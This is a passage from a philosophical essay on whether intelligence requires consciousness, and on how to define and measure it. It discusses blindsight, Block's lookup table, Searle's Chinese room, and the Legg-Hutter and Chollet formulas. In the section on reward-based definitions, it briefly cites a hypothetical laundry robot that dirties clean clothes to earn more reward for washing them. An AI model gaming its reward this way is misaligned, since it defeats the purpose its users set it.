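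Patients' caution in answering does not seem to explain every case. Derrien and colleagues describe experiments in which patients did better at choosing between two options than at saying whether anything had appeared, even after correcting for their reluctance to say yes. In other experiments, patients performed equally well in both halves of the visual field but reported awareness only in the sighted half. Some patients may have faint experiences while others have none.

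Another experiment with GY supports the view that awareness matters for intelligence. He could say which way an arrow in his blind area pointed, though he reported no awareness of it. But when researchers asked him to give the opposite answer, "right" for an arrow pointing left, he did no better than chance. The information was enough for a direct response, but GY could not use it to follow a new rule. People can use what they consciously see for almost any purpose, so in humans awareness may well accompany the flexibility that the practical criterion requires.

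It does not follow that flexibility always requires awareness. A few lines of code can read an arrow and give the opposite answer, and nobody thinks the code is aware of the arrow. Blindsight is also limited as evidence, because the patients are sentient people who lack one kind of experience. TN could feel the floor under his feet and was nervous about leaving his cane behind. At most, his walk shows that a person can do one fairly difficult thing without the experience that normally goes with it.

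### Seth on doing and being

Seth argues for a more general separation between intelligence and consciousness. He writes that intelligence is mainly about doing things, such as solving a crossword, assembling furniture or handling a tricky family situation. He suggests defining it as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means, which is close to the practical criterion. He describes consciousness as mostly about being, and as what a person loses under a deep general anaesthetic. Seth thinks people expect to find the two together elsewhere because humans have both.

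Seth blames three biases for this expectation. People treat the human case as the standard one, consider humans superior to everything else, and attribute human qualities to things that resemble humans only superficially. Language is especially persuasive. Nobody he knows of has claimed that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is conscious, although it works rather like a chatbot. When people react differently to two similar systems, there is good reason to distrust their reactions, though the difference doesn't show which one is mistaken.

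Seth also suspects that only living things can be conscious. On his account, emotions and moods come from the brain's predictions about the state of the body, which the brain has to keep alive. A computer could simulate all this without feeling anything, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. Seth admits this is a minority view and he has no decisive argument for it.

Intelligence differs from rain in that simulating it can produce the real thing. A program that simulates a chess player does play chess, and it can beat a human opponent. A sound bridge design would be just as sound if a simulated engineer had produced it. So even if Seth is right that a computer cannot produce experience by simulating it, his argument gives no reason to doubt that a computer can be intelligent.

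The cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects to drawing such a sharp line between doing and being. If everything a system does counts as intelligence, no behaviour can count as evidence of consciousness, and the question is settled by definition rather than by experiment. Scientists have learned about human consciousness by comparing what people do with and without awareness, and have linked consciousness to particular functions, including metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and making information available throughout the mind. Fleming also finds it arbitrary to suppose that consciousness might depend on biology but that planning and imagination could not.

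This is a fair objection to using the distinction as proof that machines are not conscious. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a system can be intelligent without being conscious, because Fleming leaves open which functions require consciousness. He suggests that AI systems might develop all the functions people associate with consciousness and still lack moral status.

Current AI systems make it awkward to insist that intelligence requires sentience, because anyone who does must say that models that solve unfamiliar games and prove new theorems are either sentient or not intelligent. The Intrinsic Perspective holds instead that language models have real intellectual abilities but no consciousness. It criticises the Pope and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang for denying that the models have either, since it is hard to maintain that a system understands nothing when it can discuss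 most subjects at length.

### Feeling as the source of problems

The best argument that intelligence requires sentience starts with the question of why anything is a problem at all. A dam is not a problem for a river, because it makes no difference to the river where the water goes, but it is a problem for a thirsty animal, which feels its thirst.

Kyambadde develops this idea by comparing a person with a robot. The person feels hungry, notices an apple on the table, remembers enjoying apples and eats it. Feeling is involved at every stage. It makes the person aware of their body's state, makes the apple attractive and helps them choose. The robot can also find and fetch apples, but its designers decided what would count as an apple and that apples were worth fetching. Kyambadde concludes that the person's action is their own, whereas much of the credit for the robot's success belongs to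 its designers.

Enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive, make a related argument. Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson used the example of bacteria that swim toward sugar. The sugar is food because the bacteria need it to survive, a fact that a chemical description of the molecule leaves out. On this view, a machine with nothing to lose can manipulate symbols for food or danger even though nothing is food or danger to it.

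Feeling may be especially useful for noticing unforeseen problems. A hiker whose foot hurts takes off her boot and finds a stone, although nobody told her to check for one. The pain would have alerted her just as well to a blister or a thorn. Boredom and curiosity can similarly lead people to take up pottery or astronomy without being told to. A system with a fixed list of goals would have no reason to take up either. If general intelligence includes noticing new problems and choosing new goals, feeling looks much more important for it than for playing chess.

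Kyambadde adds that every generally intelligent creature we know of has experiences, so engineers who try to build general intelligence without them are taking a risk. Success with narrow systems does not guarantee that the same approach will work for general ones.

This is a plausible account of how animals manage, but there are reasons to doubt that it is the only way. In the Stone Age, everything that flew under its own power was alive, but flying does not require being alive. The robot's dependence on its designers is also more like the person's situation than it seems. People do not choose to get hungry or to like sweet things. Natural selection gave them these motives, yet we still credit the person who works out how to reach an apple on a high branch.

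Kyambadde's thesis attributes the usefulness of experiences to four properties: people can recognise them, tell them apart, have them continuously, and have them more or less intensely. Other physical states share these properties. An overheated laptop, for example, is in a recognisable state that lasts and varies in degree. Kyambadde proposes building such states into machines, but does not claim that machines need to feel, and leaves aside whether the states feel like anything.

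As evidence, Kyambadde cites devices that let blind people "see" through touch or sound, which suggests that the particular kind of experience doesn't matter. But these devices replace one experience with another, so they don't show that people could do without experience. A better example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which stops cleaning and goes to its charger when its battery runs low. The battery reading serves one of the functions of hunger, and few people think the vacuum cleaner feels hungry. A more general system would need many such signals and some way of weighing them against each other. That is a much harder engineering problem, but nothing in the argument shows that the signals would have to be felt.

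The bacteria pose the same problem for enactivists. If bacteria feel nothing, a living thing can have needs and respond to them without sentience. If they do feel something, enactivists need to explain what feeling adds to the chemistry that already moves the bacteria toward the sugar.

GPT-6 Astra had to work out the aim of each ARC-AGI-3 game for itself. If Astra has no feelings, a system can find out what the problem is without them. But Astra did not choose the aims, because the designers had built one into each game.

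The practical criterion does not require a system to choose its own goals. Most engineers work on problems that clients bring them, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it. Someone who wants a machine to decide for itself what is worth doing wants autonomy as well as intelligence. Feeling may matter more for autonomy than for intelligence, but people can test this too by observing what machines without any known feelings do.

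### Who can be harmed

Some questions do depend on sentience, most importantly whether a being can be harmed. A broken leg is bad for the dog itself, while damage to a car is bad only for the people who own or use it. Seth writes that conscious things have a moral standing that other things lack, or at least that the case for protecting them is more straightforward. He thinks nobody should try to build conscious machines, because doing so could create new kinds of suffering on an enormous scale.

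A system could meet the practical criterion for intelligence whether or not it felt anything. In *Don't mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness*, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that a superintelligence might be "experientially empty". Even a conscious machine might have experiences that were never pleasant or unpleasant, and it would be hard to say how anyone could make such a machine suffer.

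Things with little intelligence may be able to suffer, too. Schneider is less concerned about chatbots than about the living human neurons that a company called Cortical Labs grows on silicon chips. A single chip is far simpler than a mouse's brain, but Schneider thinks larger assemblies of these chips might become conscious. Seth has a similar worry about cerebral organoids, small brain-like structures that researchers grow from stem cells. Someone who ranked the chips and organoids by their ability to solve problems would put them far below a chatbot and might never ask whether they could be in pain.

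Mistakes in either direction would be harmful. If people treat sentient machines as tools, they may cause suffering without noticing. If they give rights to machines that feel nothing, Seth points out, they may be unable to shut down a dangerous system and will have given up that power for no good reason. Whether a chatbot companion really cares about its user also depends on more than how well it chooses its words.

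Fleming questions whether consciousness is the right basis for moral status. He suggests that moral status may depend instead on features of biology, such as the frailty of living things and their need to keep their bodies in balance. On that view, even a conscious machine might have no moral claim on anyone. This seems hard to accept if the machine could be in agony. But if Fleming is right, knowing that a system is intelligent would help even less in deciding how to treat it.

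Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief, partly because many doctors believed that newborns could hardly feel pain. The practice changed after researchers found that surgery put newborns under severe physical stress and that those given proper anaesthesia recovered better, findings that did not require testing the babies' ability to solve problems.

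## Whether good performance is enough

If intelligence requires neither Turing-completeness nor sentience, it might just be the ability to solve problems, as strength is the ability to lift heavy things. Or that ability might only be evidence of intelligence, as a fever is evidence of an infection. People can have a fever without an infection, so if solving problems is only evidence, something might solve them without being intelligent.

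### Judging machines as we judge people

In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary asking whether AI already has human-level intelligence. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen answered that it does. They started from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the main steps of their argument:

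1. People can recognise clear cases of general intelligence without knowing its exact boundaries. Humans have it, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at arithmetic.
2. People judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head. No single test is decisive, but the evidence adds up.
3. The same standard should apply to machines, and asking more of them than of people is a bias.
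4. Current language models meet that standard, so they have general intelligence.

For the fourth step, the four researchers sorted the evidence into tiers, according to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for their university. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation. The next includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. The researchers thought the best models had reached the first two tiers. Johnson also mentions a 2025 Turing test in which judges tried to identify the human in text chats. They picked GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.

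The first step is the idea behind any practical criterion, and the second describes fairly well what people do. Some critics attacked the fourth step. Marcus objects in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high scores on benchmarks are not the same as flexibility in the real world. His objection is to which performances the researchers counted, so better performances could answer it. A more basic objection is that no performance could be enough.

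### Maudlin's lookup table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in a comment on Daily Nous that intelligence can't be the ability to do tasks. His example is a lookup table, a list that pairs each possible input with an output. In principle, a large enough table could handle any task that consists of typing replies to typed messages, but Maudlin says nobody would call the table intelligent.

Maudlin accepts that behaviour is evidence of intelligence, but thinks we should weigh it together with everything else we know. If someone answers hard questions well, it matters whether they had a phone under the table. Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that something in a grocery grew on a tree, but not if many people have been making imitations.

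Suppose one in 1,000 apples at a grocery store is wax, and the wax ones look just like real ones. An apple there that looks real has a 99.9 percent chance of being real. The chance falls to 10 percent for an identical-looking apple in a theatre's props room, where nine in ten apples are wax.

This makes the third step of the commentary ambiguous. "The same standard" could mean that the same answers always justify the same conclusion, which the example of the apples shows is wrong. It could also mean that the same rules of evidence apply to people and machines. That is reasonable, but then the evidence includes how a machine arrived at its answers.

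Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so a good answer may be one that somebody has already written down. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) quotes a paper about AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Researchers had announced solutions to four of the problems as new, then found the results already in the literature. The models may have worked out the results independently, but nobody could tell from the solutions alone. Copying is a much less plausible explanation when a model proves something nobody had proved before, or wins a private game on its first attempt.

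Maudlin is right that behaviour doesn't define intelligence and that background knowledge matters, but neither point shows that language models lack intelligence. Maudlin also argues that these models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

### Block's machine

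Maudlin's argument goes back to 1981, when the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* described such a machine in detail. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had suggested something similar in 1956. Block was attacking the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He used the word "capacity" to make this view as strong as possible, since a paralysed person, or a clever one who pretends to be stupid, still has the capacity to reply sensibly.

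Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A very large team lists every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by deciding what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.

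Block describes a machine that can reply sensibly to anything, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

Psychologism doesn't require machines to think as humans do. Block rules out only one way of producing sensible replies. He imagines that people befriend Martians, enjoy their films, and then learn that Martian minds work quite differently from human ones. He says it would be crude chauvinism to decide that the Martians had never been intelligent.

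### The size of the table

Even a table for very short messages would be enormous. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27 possibilities for each character. The number of strings of 100 characters, about the length of one ordinary sentence, is

27^100 ≈ 10^143.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so every atom would have to store about 10^63 entries.

Most of these strings are gibberish, and leaving them out saves a lot of space, but not enough. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations.

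The programmers could save more space by preparing only one reply to each of the judge's remarks. The judge could still choose from about 10^15 sentences at each of 50 turns, so the table would need about (10^15)^50 = 10^750 entries. The judge's first six remarks alone allow 10^90 different conversations, ten billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Maudlin calls the objection about the table's size "true but beside the point". The argument is about what "intelligent" means, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. If "bird" meant "animal that can fly", a flying pig would be a bird, so the definition is wrong even though no flying pigs exist. Block likewise says the machine only has to be logically possible. He adds that if matter were infinitely divisible, the whole table might fit inside a head.

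The table's size matters a great deal, though, to someone who wants to know whether an actual machine is intelligent. A complete table would be too large to exist, so a machine that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge likes must work some other way. Block warns that this method could still be unimpressive, such as a smaller table combined with a set of tricks. The judge can make that less likely by asking harder questions.

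### Who solved the problems?

Maudlin seems easy to answer under the practical criterion, which requires a system to solve unforeseen problems. The table's makers foresaw every question and prepared every reply, so they solved the problems and the table only delivers their solutions.

Block makes the same point with an example. If the machine produces a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it, so the programmer deserves the credit. But if engineers build a machine that can learn and reason, its solutions are its own, just as a child's ideas are the child's although the parents produced the child. Chollet similarly distinguishes what is new to a system from what is new to its developers.

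Block also describes a man who plays two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius. He repeats each grandmaster's moves against the other, a trick he read about in a comic book. Anyone who finds this out stops admiring his chess, although the moves are just as good.

The criterion gives the right answer about the lookup table, but only by considering where the replies came from, so it isn't a test of performance alone. Two machines could hold the same conversation word for word, one by looking up its replies and the other by working them out, and only the second could count as intelligent.

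A table that nobody made is harder to exclude. In a footnote, Block imagines one that comes into existence by a cosmic accident. It has no makers or experience that could have supplied its answers, so every question it answers is unforeseen by the definition of an unforeseen problem. Block says this table would be just as unintelligent as one that somebody made, because it produces replies in just as simple a way.

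The definition needs a small change so that a problem counts as unforeseen only if the solver doesn't already contain a ready solution, wherever that solution came from. The accidental table also fails the criterion's steering requirement. If someone replaces one of its replies with nonsense, the machine will type the nonsense when that reply comes up, because nothing in it checks whether a reply makes sense.

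Both answers depend on what happens inside the machine, so the criterion is a mild form of psychologism. It always required a process that steers toward solutions, in addition to good performance. This excludes stored answers and aimless processes but doesn't prescribe a particular mechanism, so Martians, crows and computers can all meet the criterion.

People can often detect stored answers without inspecting a system's internal workings. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12. The table can't give the answer to 13 × 12, but someone who knows how to multiply can. Every table that people could actually build has a limit, so a tester who suspects one can ask about something its makers are unlikely to have included.

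Another of Block's machines poses a harder problem for the criterion. It starts with the position and speed of every particle in a philosopher's body and calculates what the philosopher's fingers would type. It stores no replies and could continue for ten years as easily as for an hour. Block thinks it is arguably not intelligent, because it is doing physics rather than philosophy, but he says his argument is incomplete.

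This machine, or at least the simulation running on it, is intelligent by the practical criterion, because it can answer questions that nobody prepared for, and the simulated philosopher will try another argument if the first one fails. This seems the right result, since nobody had thought of the machine's puns before it made them, unlike the puns in the lookup table, which a programmer thought of in advance.

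### Known mechanisms and stage magic

If it matters how a system works, we may already know enough about language models to decide whether they are intelligent. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models alike as black boxes. Nobody fully understands how brains produce thought, but engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this explains what the models do, so there is no reason to call them intelligent as well. On this view, anyone who claims that a machine is intelligent would have to show that its known mechanism cannot fully explain its behaviour.

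But by this standard, people would stop being intelligent as soon as neuroscientists fully explained them. Explaining every human remark in terms of nerve cells would show how people manage to be intelligent, not that they aren't. "It predicts tokens" is also a very incomplete explanation, since it is true of both a model that gets a proof right and one that gets it wrong.

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) compares AI to stage magic. Penn and Teller's sleight of hand can't produce real magic, however good it becomes. Feser argues that computers likewise can only simulate intelligence, because they respond only to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning.

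But simulated problem solving, unlike simulated rain or magic, can be real problem solving. If a program appears to have solved an equation and its answer is right, then it has solved the equation.

Feser has a better point about definitions. A miner who defines gold as "a yellow metal" can't use that definition to show that a nugget is gold, since pyrite would pass too. But the miner can tell them apart by weighing the nugget, because gold is nearly four times as dense as pyrite. More testing exposes most imitations, provided it is the right kind. For Feser, the right test would show whether a machine forms abstract concepts, combines them into propositions and reasons from them, but Feser doesn't think any output could establish this.

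### The Chinese room

Feser's distinction between form and meaning comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines being locked in a room with a rule book in English and batches of Chinese characters, which he can't read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, which refer only to the shapes of the characters, and sends back answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word of the conversation. He concludes that a computer wouldn't understand it either, since running a program is also just following rules about symbols.

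According to the systems reply, Searle is wrong to consider only whether the man understands Chinese. The man is one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the notes he makes as he works. The whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a person can understand English although no single nerve cell does.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that any of the characters meant "hamburger". His opponents can reply that the man would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that we learn nothing about the second by questioning the first in English. Neither side can force the other to concede. Searle finds it obvious that memorising rules adds no understanding, and his opponents say he doesn't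 know what it would be like to memorise rules that good.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson describes a response that many critics have made to Searle's Chinese room. They argue that the story encourages readers to picture the rules as something simple, like a giant lookup table, which wouldn't understand anything but also couldn't exist. A program small enough to exist would need ways to represent abstract concepts, to learn and to reason, so it is less obvious that it would understand nothing. Aaronson finds this response very interesting but is reluctant to decide whether a program's size can determine whether it has a mind.

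Searle grants that the Chinese room gives excellent answers. If it can also answer questions that its rule book's authors never considered, and correct its mistakes, it meets the practical criterion. Someone who asks it in Chinese how to repair a pump will get instructions that work, whether or not anything in the room knows what a pump is. A person who cares about being understood, perhaps by a friend or a therapist, has a reason to want more than good answers. Turing's imaginary examination about the sonnet would test the room's answers more closely, but Searle's argument allows the room to pass it.

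### Speed and resources

The man in the room would also be extremely slow, like LeCun's person with pens and paper. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in another comment on Daily Nous, suggests that speed matters to intelligence itself. He thinks it natural to read Turing as saying that intelligence means behaving in ways that suit a range of circumstances, which presumably requires acting fast enough. A universal Turing machine is usually much slower than the machine it imitates, so it may also be much less intelligent.

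If speed is part of performance, the lookup table performs very badly. Suppose each of the 10^90 entries needed for six remarks took up one atom, and the atoms were as close together as in a solid. The table would be a ball with a radius of about 14,000 light-years. Even ignoring that it would collapse into a black hole, a reply stored at the edge would take at least 14,000 years to reach a judge at the centre. Maudlin can still imagine a table that breaks the laws of physics and answers at once, so requiring speed doesn't answer his objection to the definition. But the table's slowness is another reason to set it aside when judging real machines.

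Dennett suggested defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each further step multiplies the resources required. Block's table fails this test because each new remark from the judge makes it 10^15 times larger. Block replied that Dennett had conceded his main point by adding a condition about what goes on inside. He also thought that human minds might only postpone such an explosion, in which case humans would not be intelligent under a strict version of the definition.

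One commenter on Leiter Reports proposes comparing a machine only with a human who uses the same energy and space. The commenter likens current practice to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and claiming to have achieved flight. This is a fair complaint about claims of efficiency, but a system that uses a lot of energy and space to solve a new problem has still solved it. Resource use therefore seems a better criterion for comparing intelligent systems than for deciding which systems are intelligent.

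Easwaran also doubts that all systems fall on one scale. Humans are clearly more general than thermostats, but some animals and artificial systems have such a different range from humans that neither is more general than the other. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* commentary, similarly describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. This is a problem for the phrase "human-level", but a system doesn't have to match humans in everything to meet the practical criterion.

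### Taking a machine to be intelligent

In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport says that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a language model to be intelligent. He describes two kinds of judge, who can reach opposite verdicts on the same model. A credulous judge has a friendly chat with the model and treats it as a person who knows things. An incredulous judge, typically an AI expert, probes it for weaknesses and finds that it lacks something a fully intelligent human would have.

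Most people are credulous judges of AI systems without knowing it. Someone who searches the web and accepts the AI-written answer at the top of the page is treating the system like a knowledgeable human, and may act on the answer. Rapaport points out that this causes social and moral problems whether or not the system has passed a Turing test. The problems don't depend on whether the system is really intelligent either, since bad medical advice does the same harm to a patient who follows it, whatever its source.

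Rapaport is right about the effects of people's beliefs, but people can be wrong about what they are dealing with. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. According to Block, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program privately. If she had asked it for help with something it had no trick for, such as planning a journey, it would probably have asked why she wanted to travel.

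## When a formal definition is needed

The practical criterion can tell Weizenbaum's program from a travel agent, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two travel agents. A distinction that Chen takes from Carnap explains why. Some concepts sort things into classes ("warm" and "cold"), some put them in order ("warmer"), and some give them numbers (temperature). The practical criterion only sorts things into classes, so people who want an order or a number have to add something to it.

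Suppose one system solves forty kinds of problems very well and another solves sixty kinds passably. Both are intelligent by the criterion, but it doesn't settle which is more intelligent. Counting solved problems can also be misleading, because the count can rise without any increase in intelligence. Chen imagines a person operating a robot with superhuman strength and precision. That person can solve problems that nobody could solve with bare hands, but the robot doesn't make them more intelligent.

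The criterion is also hard to apply near a threshold. If a university required special permission for experiments on "intelligent animals", researchers who worked with chimpanzees would know they had to ask, but those who worked with goldfish would be less sure, because the criterion doesn't specify how many kinds of problems count as "many".

Proving a theorem requires exact definitions. Wolpert and Macready could prove their no-free-lunch theorems because they gave "all possible problems" an exact meaning. A theorem about systems that solve "many" kinds of problems would have to specify how many, because it might be true for five and false for five hundred.

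### Legg and Hutter's measure

The best-known formal definition comes from Legg and Hutter, who collected the definitions behind Højer's survey. In 2007 they summed up what those definitions had in common as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is its intelligence. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game that awards points. It is computable if a program could run it. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that could run the environment.

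Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. This reflects the old advice to prefer simple explanations. It also keeps the total weight finite, because with a suitable encoding the weights of the infinitely many computable environments add up to no more than 1. The weights also avoid the no-free-lunch theorems, because they favour environments with simple patterns.

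Suppose there are only two environments, with K equal to 3 and 10. Their weights are 2^(−3) = 0.125 and 2^(−10) ≈ 0.00098.

| Agent | Reward where K = 3 | Reward where K = 10 | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.00098 × 0.1 | 0.113 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.00098 × 1.0 | 0.063 |

A scores much higher than B, although B's plain average (0.75) is higher than A's (0.5). B's perfect performance in the more complex environment adds less than 0.001 to its score. Real activities have far longer programs than these. If the shortest program for chess took 10,000 bits, losing every game would lower an agent's score by less than one part in 10^3,000.

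The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Chess would be very short in a language with a built-in command for playing it. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, a particular universal Turing machine on which to measure every program. On another machine, the two lengths in the example might be the other way round:

| Agent | Reward where K = 10 | Reward where K = 3 | Score |
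|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.013 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.125 |

Now B wins by a wide margin, although neither agent has changed.

Mathematicians usually don't worry about which universal machine is chosen, because a program for one will run on another with a translator in front of it. K can therefore never change by more than the length of the translator, and a few hundred bits hardly matter in a program of a billion bits. This formula is far more sensitive, since a change of only 7 bits multiplies or divides a weight by 128. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable agent, however foolish, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can.

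### Why nobody can compute K

Even after choosing a reference machine, nobody can calculate the weights in general. Any program that produces the environment gives an upper limit for K, but showing that it is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and Turing's argument about the halting problem implies that no method can always tell which of them will eventually produce something.

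A proof by contradiction makes the point more directly. Consider only environments that display a fixed sequence of 0s and 1s, and suppose someone has a 10,000-bit program that computes K for all of them. With perhaps 1,000 more bits, a programmer could make it go through the sequences in order and display the first one whose K is more than a million. There must be one, because there are infinitely many sequences and only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. But the programmer has just displayed that sequence with a program of 11,000 bits, so its K is at most 11,000. It can't also be more than a million, so the program that computes K can't exist. (If it were longer than a million bits, the same argument would work with a larger number.)

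The formula is still useful for proofs. Hutter had already described AIXI, an ideal agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under weights of this kind. No computer could run AIXI, but mathematicians can prove theorems about it.

A rougher version of the definition can be used to compare two actual programs. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness used random programs in a very small programming language as environments, and ran agents in each for a limited time. This gives each agent a score, but the score measures success in environments whose programs happen to be short in that language.

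### Counting the cost of learning

Under Chollet's definition, skill counts less toward intelligence if it comes from built-in knowledge or long practice. As Goldfeder and colleagues quote him, Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. The efficiency is relative to priors (what the system knows at the start), experience (what it takes in while learning) and generalization difficulty (how far the test differs from what it practised).

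Chollet's full formula also weights different tasks and courses of training. Without those weights, each task contributes roughly

skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Suppose two programs learn a new card game and end up playing equally well. The first started with 6 units of relevant knowledge and the second with 1, and each needed 4 units of practice. If skill and difficulty are both 1, the first scores 1/10 and the second 1/5. The second program is twice as intelligent by this measure, although you couldn't tell from watching them play.

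Block's lookup table scores zero on this measure because nothing in the test differs from what it has stored. The measure also makes it harder for a company to get a high score by adding training data.

Chollet defines the quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute them exactly. Even an estimate would require knowing how much of a system's knowledge is relevant to the task, which is hard to judge when, for example, the knowledge comes from the internet and the task is a card game. The ARC-AGI tests avoid this calculation by using only tasks that require knowledge nearly everyone has.

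Chollet's definition counts experience against a system, so one that needs hundreds of thousands of examples gets a low score. Chen seems to misread the definition as assuming unlimited data and computing power, and objects that it would make AI systems far more intelligent than people because they can quickly memorise hundreds of thousands of examples.

Two of Chen's other objections are stronger. Children learn some things faster than adults, so the definition seems to imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Learners also progress at different rates at different stages. One student might reach 90 percent on a test after 10 hours and 95 percent after 40, while another takes 20 hours to reach 90 percent but only 25 to reach 95. Which student is the more efficient learner depends on whether the target is 90 or 95 percent.

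### What the tests test

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed a definition that requires no estimates. He wrote that measurable intelligence "is simply what the tests of intelligence test", at least until further scientific observation allowed psychologists to extend the definition. Chen explains that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggested to Boring that the tests had a common factor. Each test also requires some special ability, such as a good vocabulary, but he thought these abilities would cancel out in the total score.

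Boring knew this definition was narrow but considered it the only starting point for a rigorous discussion. Psychologists who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree that a child scored 112. They can then find out what correlates with high scores, as school results do to a considerable extent.

But a psychologist who accepts the definition can no longer call a test misleading, just as the mineralogist can't call a scratch a bad guide to hardness. The definition also excludes anyone who can't take the test, including babies, dogs and people who can't read the questions. Average scores have risen by between 5 and 25 points a generation (the Flynn effect), so the definition implies that people are much more intelligent than their grandparents were. Most psychologists don't believe that, so they must have some other idea of intelligence in mind.

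Using IQ tests on machines adds further problems. An IQ score ranks the test-taker against other people. The average on most tests is 100, and a machine that scores 130 has done better on those questions than about 98 percent of people would. A person's score is also evidence about many of their other abilities, because human abilities tend to be correlated. We can't assume that a machine's abilities are correlated in the same way, especially if its training data contained similar questions. Chen mentions that researchers have built programs specifically to solve IQ problems.

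### Six definitions and three demands

Chen judges six definitions by Carnap's requirements of similarity, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. A satisfactory definition must not fail badly on any of them.

| Intelligence as | In its favour, according to Chen | Chen's main objections |
|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests test | Easy to test, and very fruitful in human psychology | Too narrow, and a machine's score may not reflect its other abilities |
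| Solving complex problems | Simple, and close to how AI researchers measure progress | "Complex" is inexact, because difficulty depends on the solver |
| Maximising reward | Simple, and useful in machine learning | People and machines have rewards that nobody can compare |
| Achieving goals or adapting across environments | Simple, and the closest to a consensus among experts | Too broad, since viruses adapt too, and nobody can test every environment |
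| Learning efficiently | Testable, and encourages better designs | Children would be more intelligent than adults |
| Predicting accurately | Simple and easy to test | A weather-forecasting system would be intelligent |

The fourth row covers both Legg and Hutter's definition and Wang's. Chen cites a 2018 survey of experts in which 56 percent agreed with Wang's definition, the highest share for any of the nine definitions.

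For the definition based on reward, Chen gives the example of a laundry robot that is rewarded for washing dirty clothes. It could maximise its reward by making clean clothes dirty first, but few people would consider that intelligent. The definition based on prediction counts two people as equally intelligent if both correctly predict rain, even if only one of them takes an umbrella.

Chen therefore proposes a seventh definition, the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction. This definition explains the umbrella example and excludes the weather-forecasting system, which gains nothing from its forecasts. But it isn't clear what would benefit a machine. Chen rejects the reward definition partly because rewards mean different things for people and machines, and "benefit" seems to have the same problem.

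The practical criterion is closest to the second definition. It avoids the word "complex", but "many" and "unforeseen" are no more exact, so Chen's objection applies to it too.

Goldfeder and colleagues set different conditions because they want a definition that can guide a whole research field. It must be feasible, meaning that a system could in theory satisfy it. It must be internally consistent, so a definition that claims to be about general intelligence has to be general. It must also be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They find that Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible, Chollet's is not internally consistent, and OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" is not assessable.

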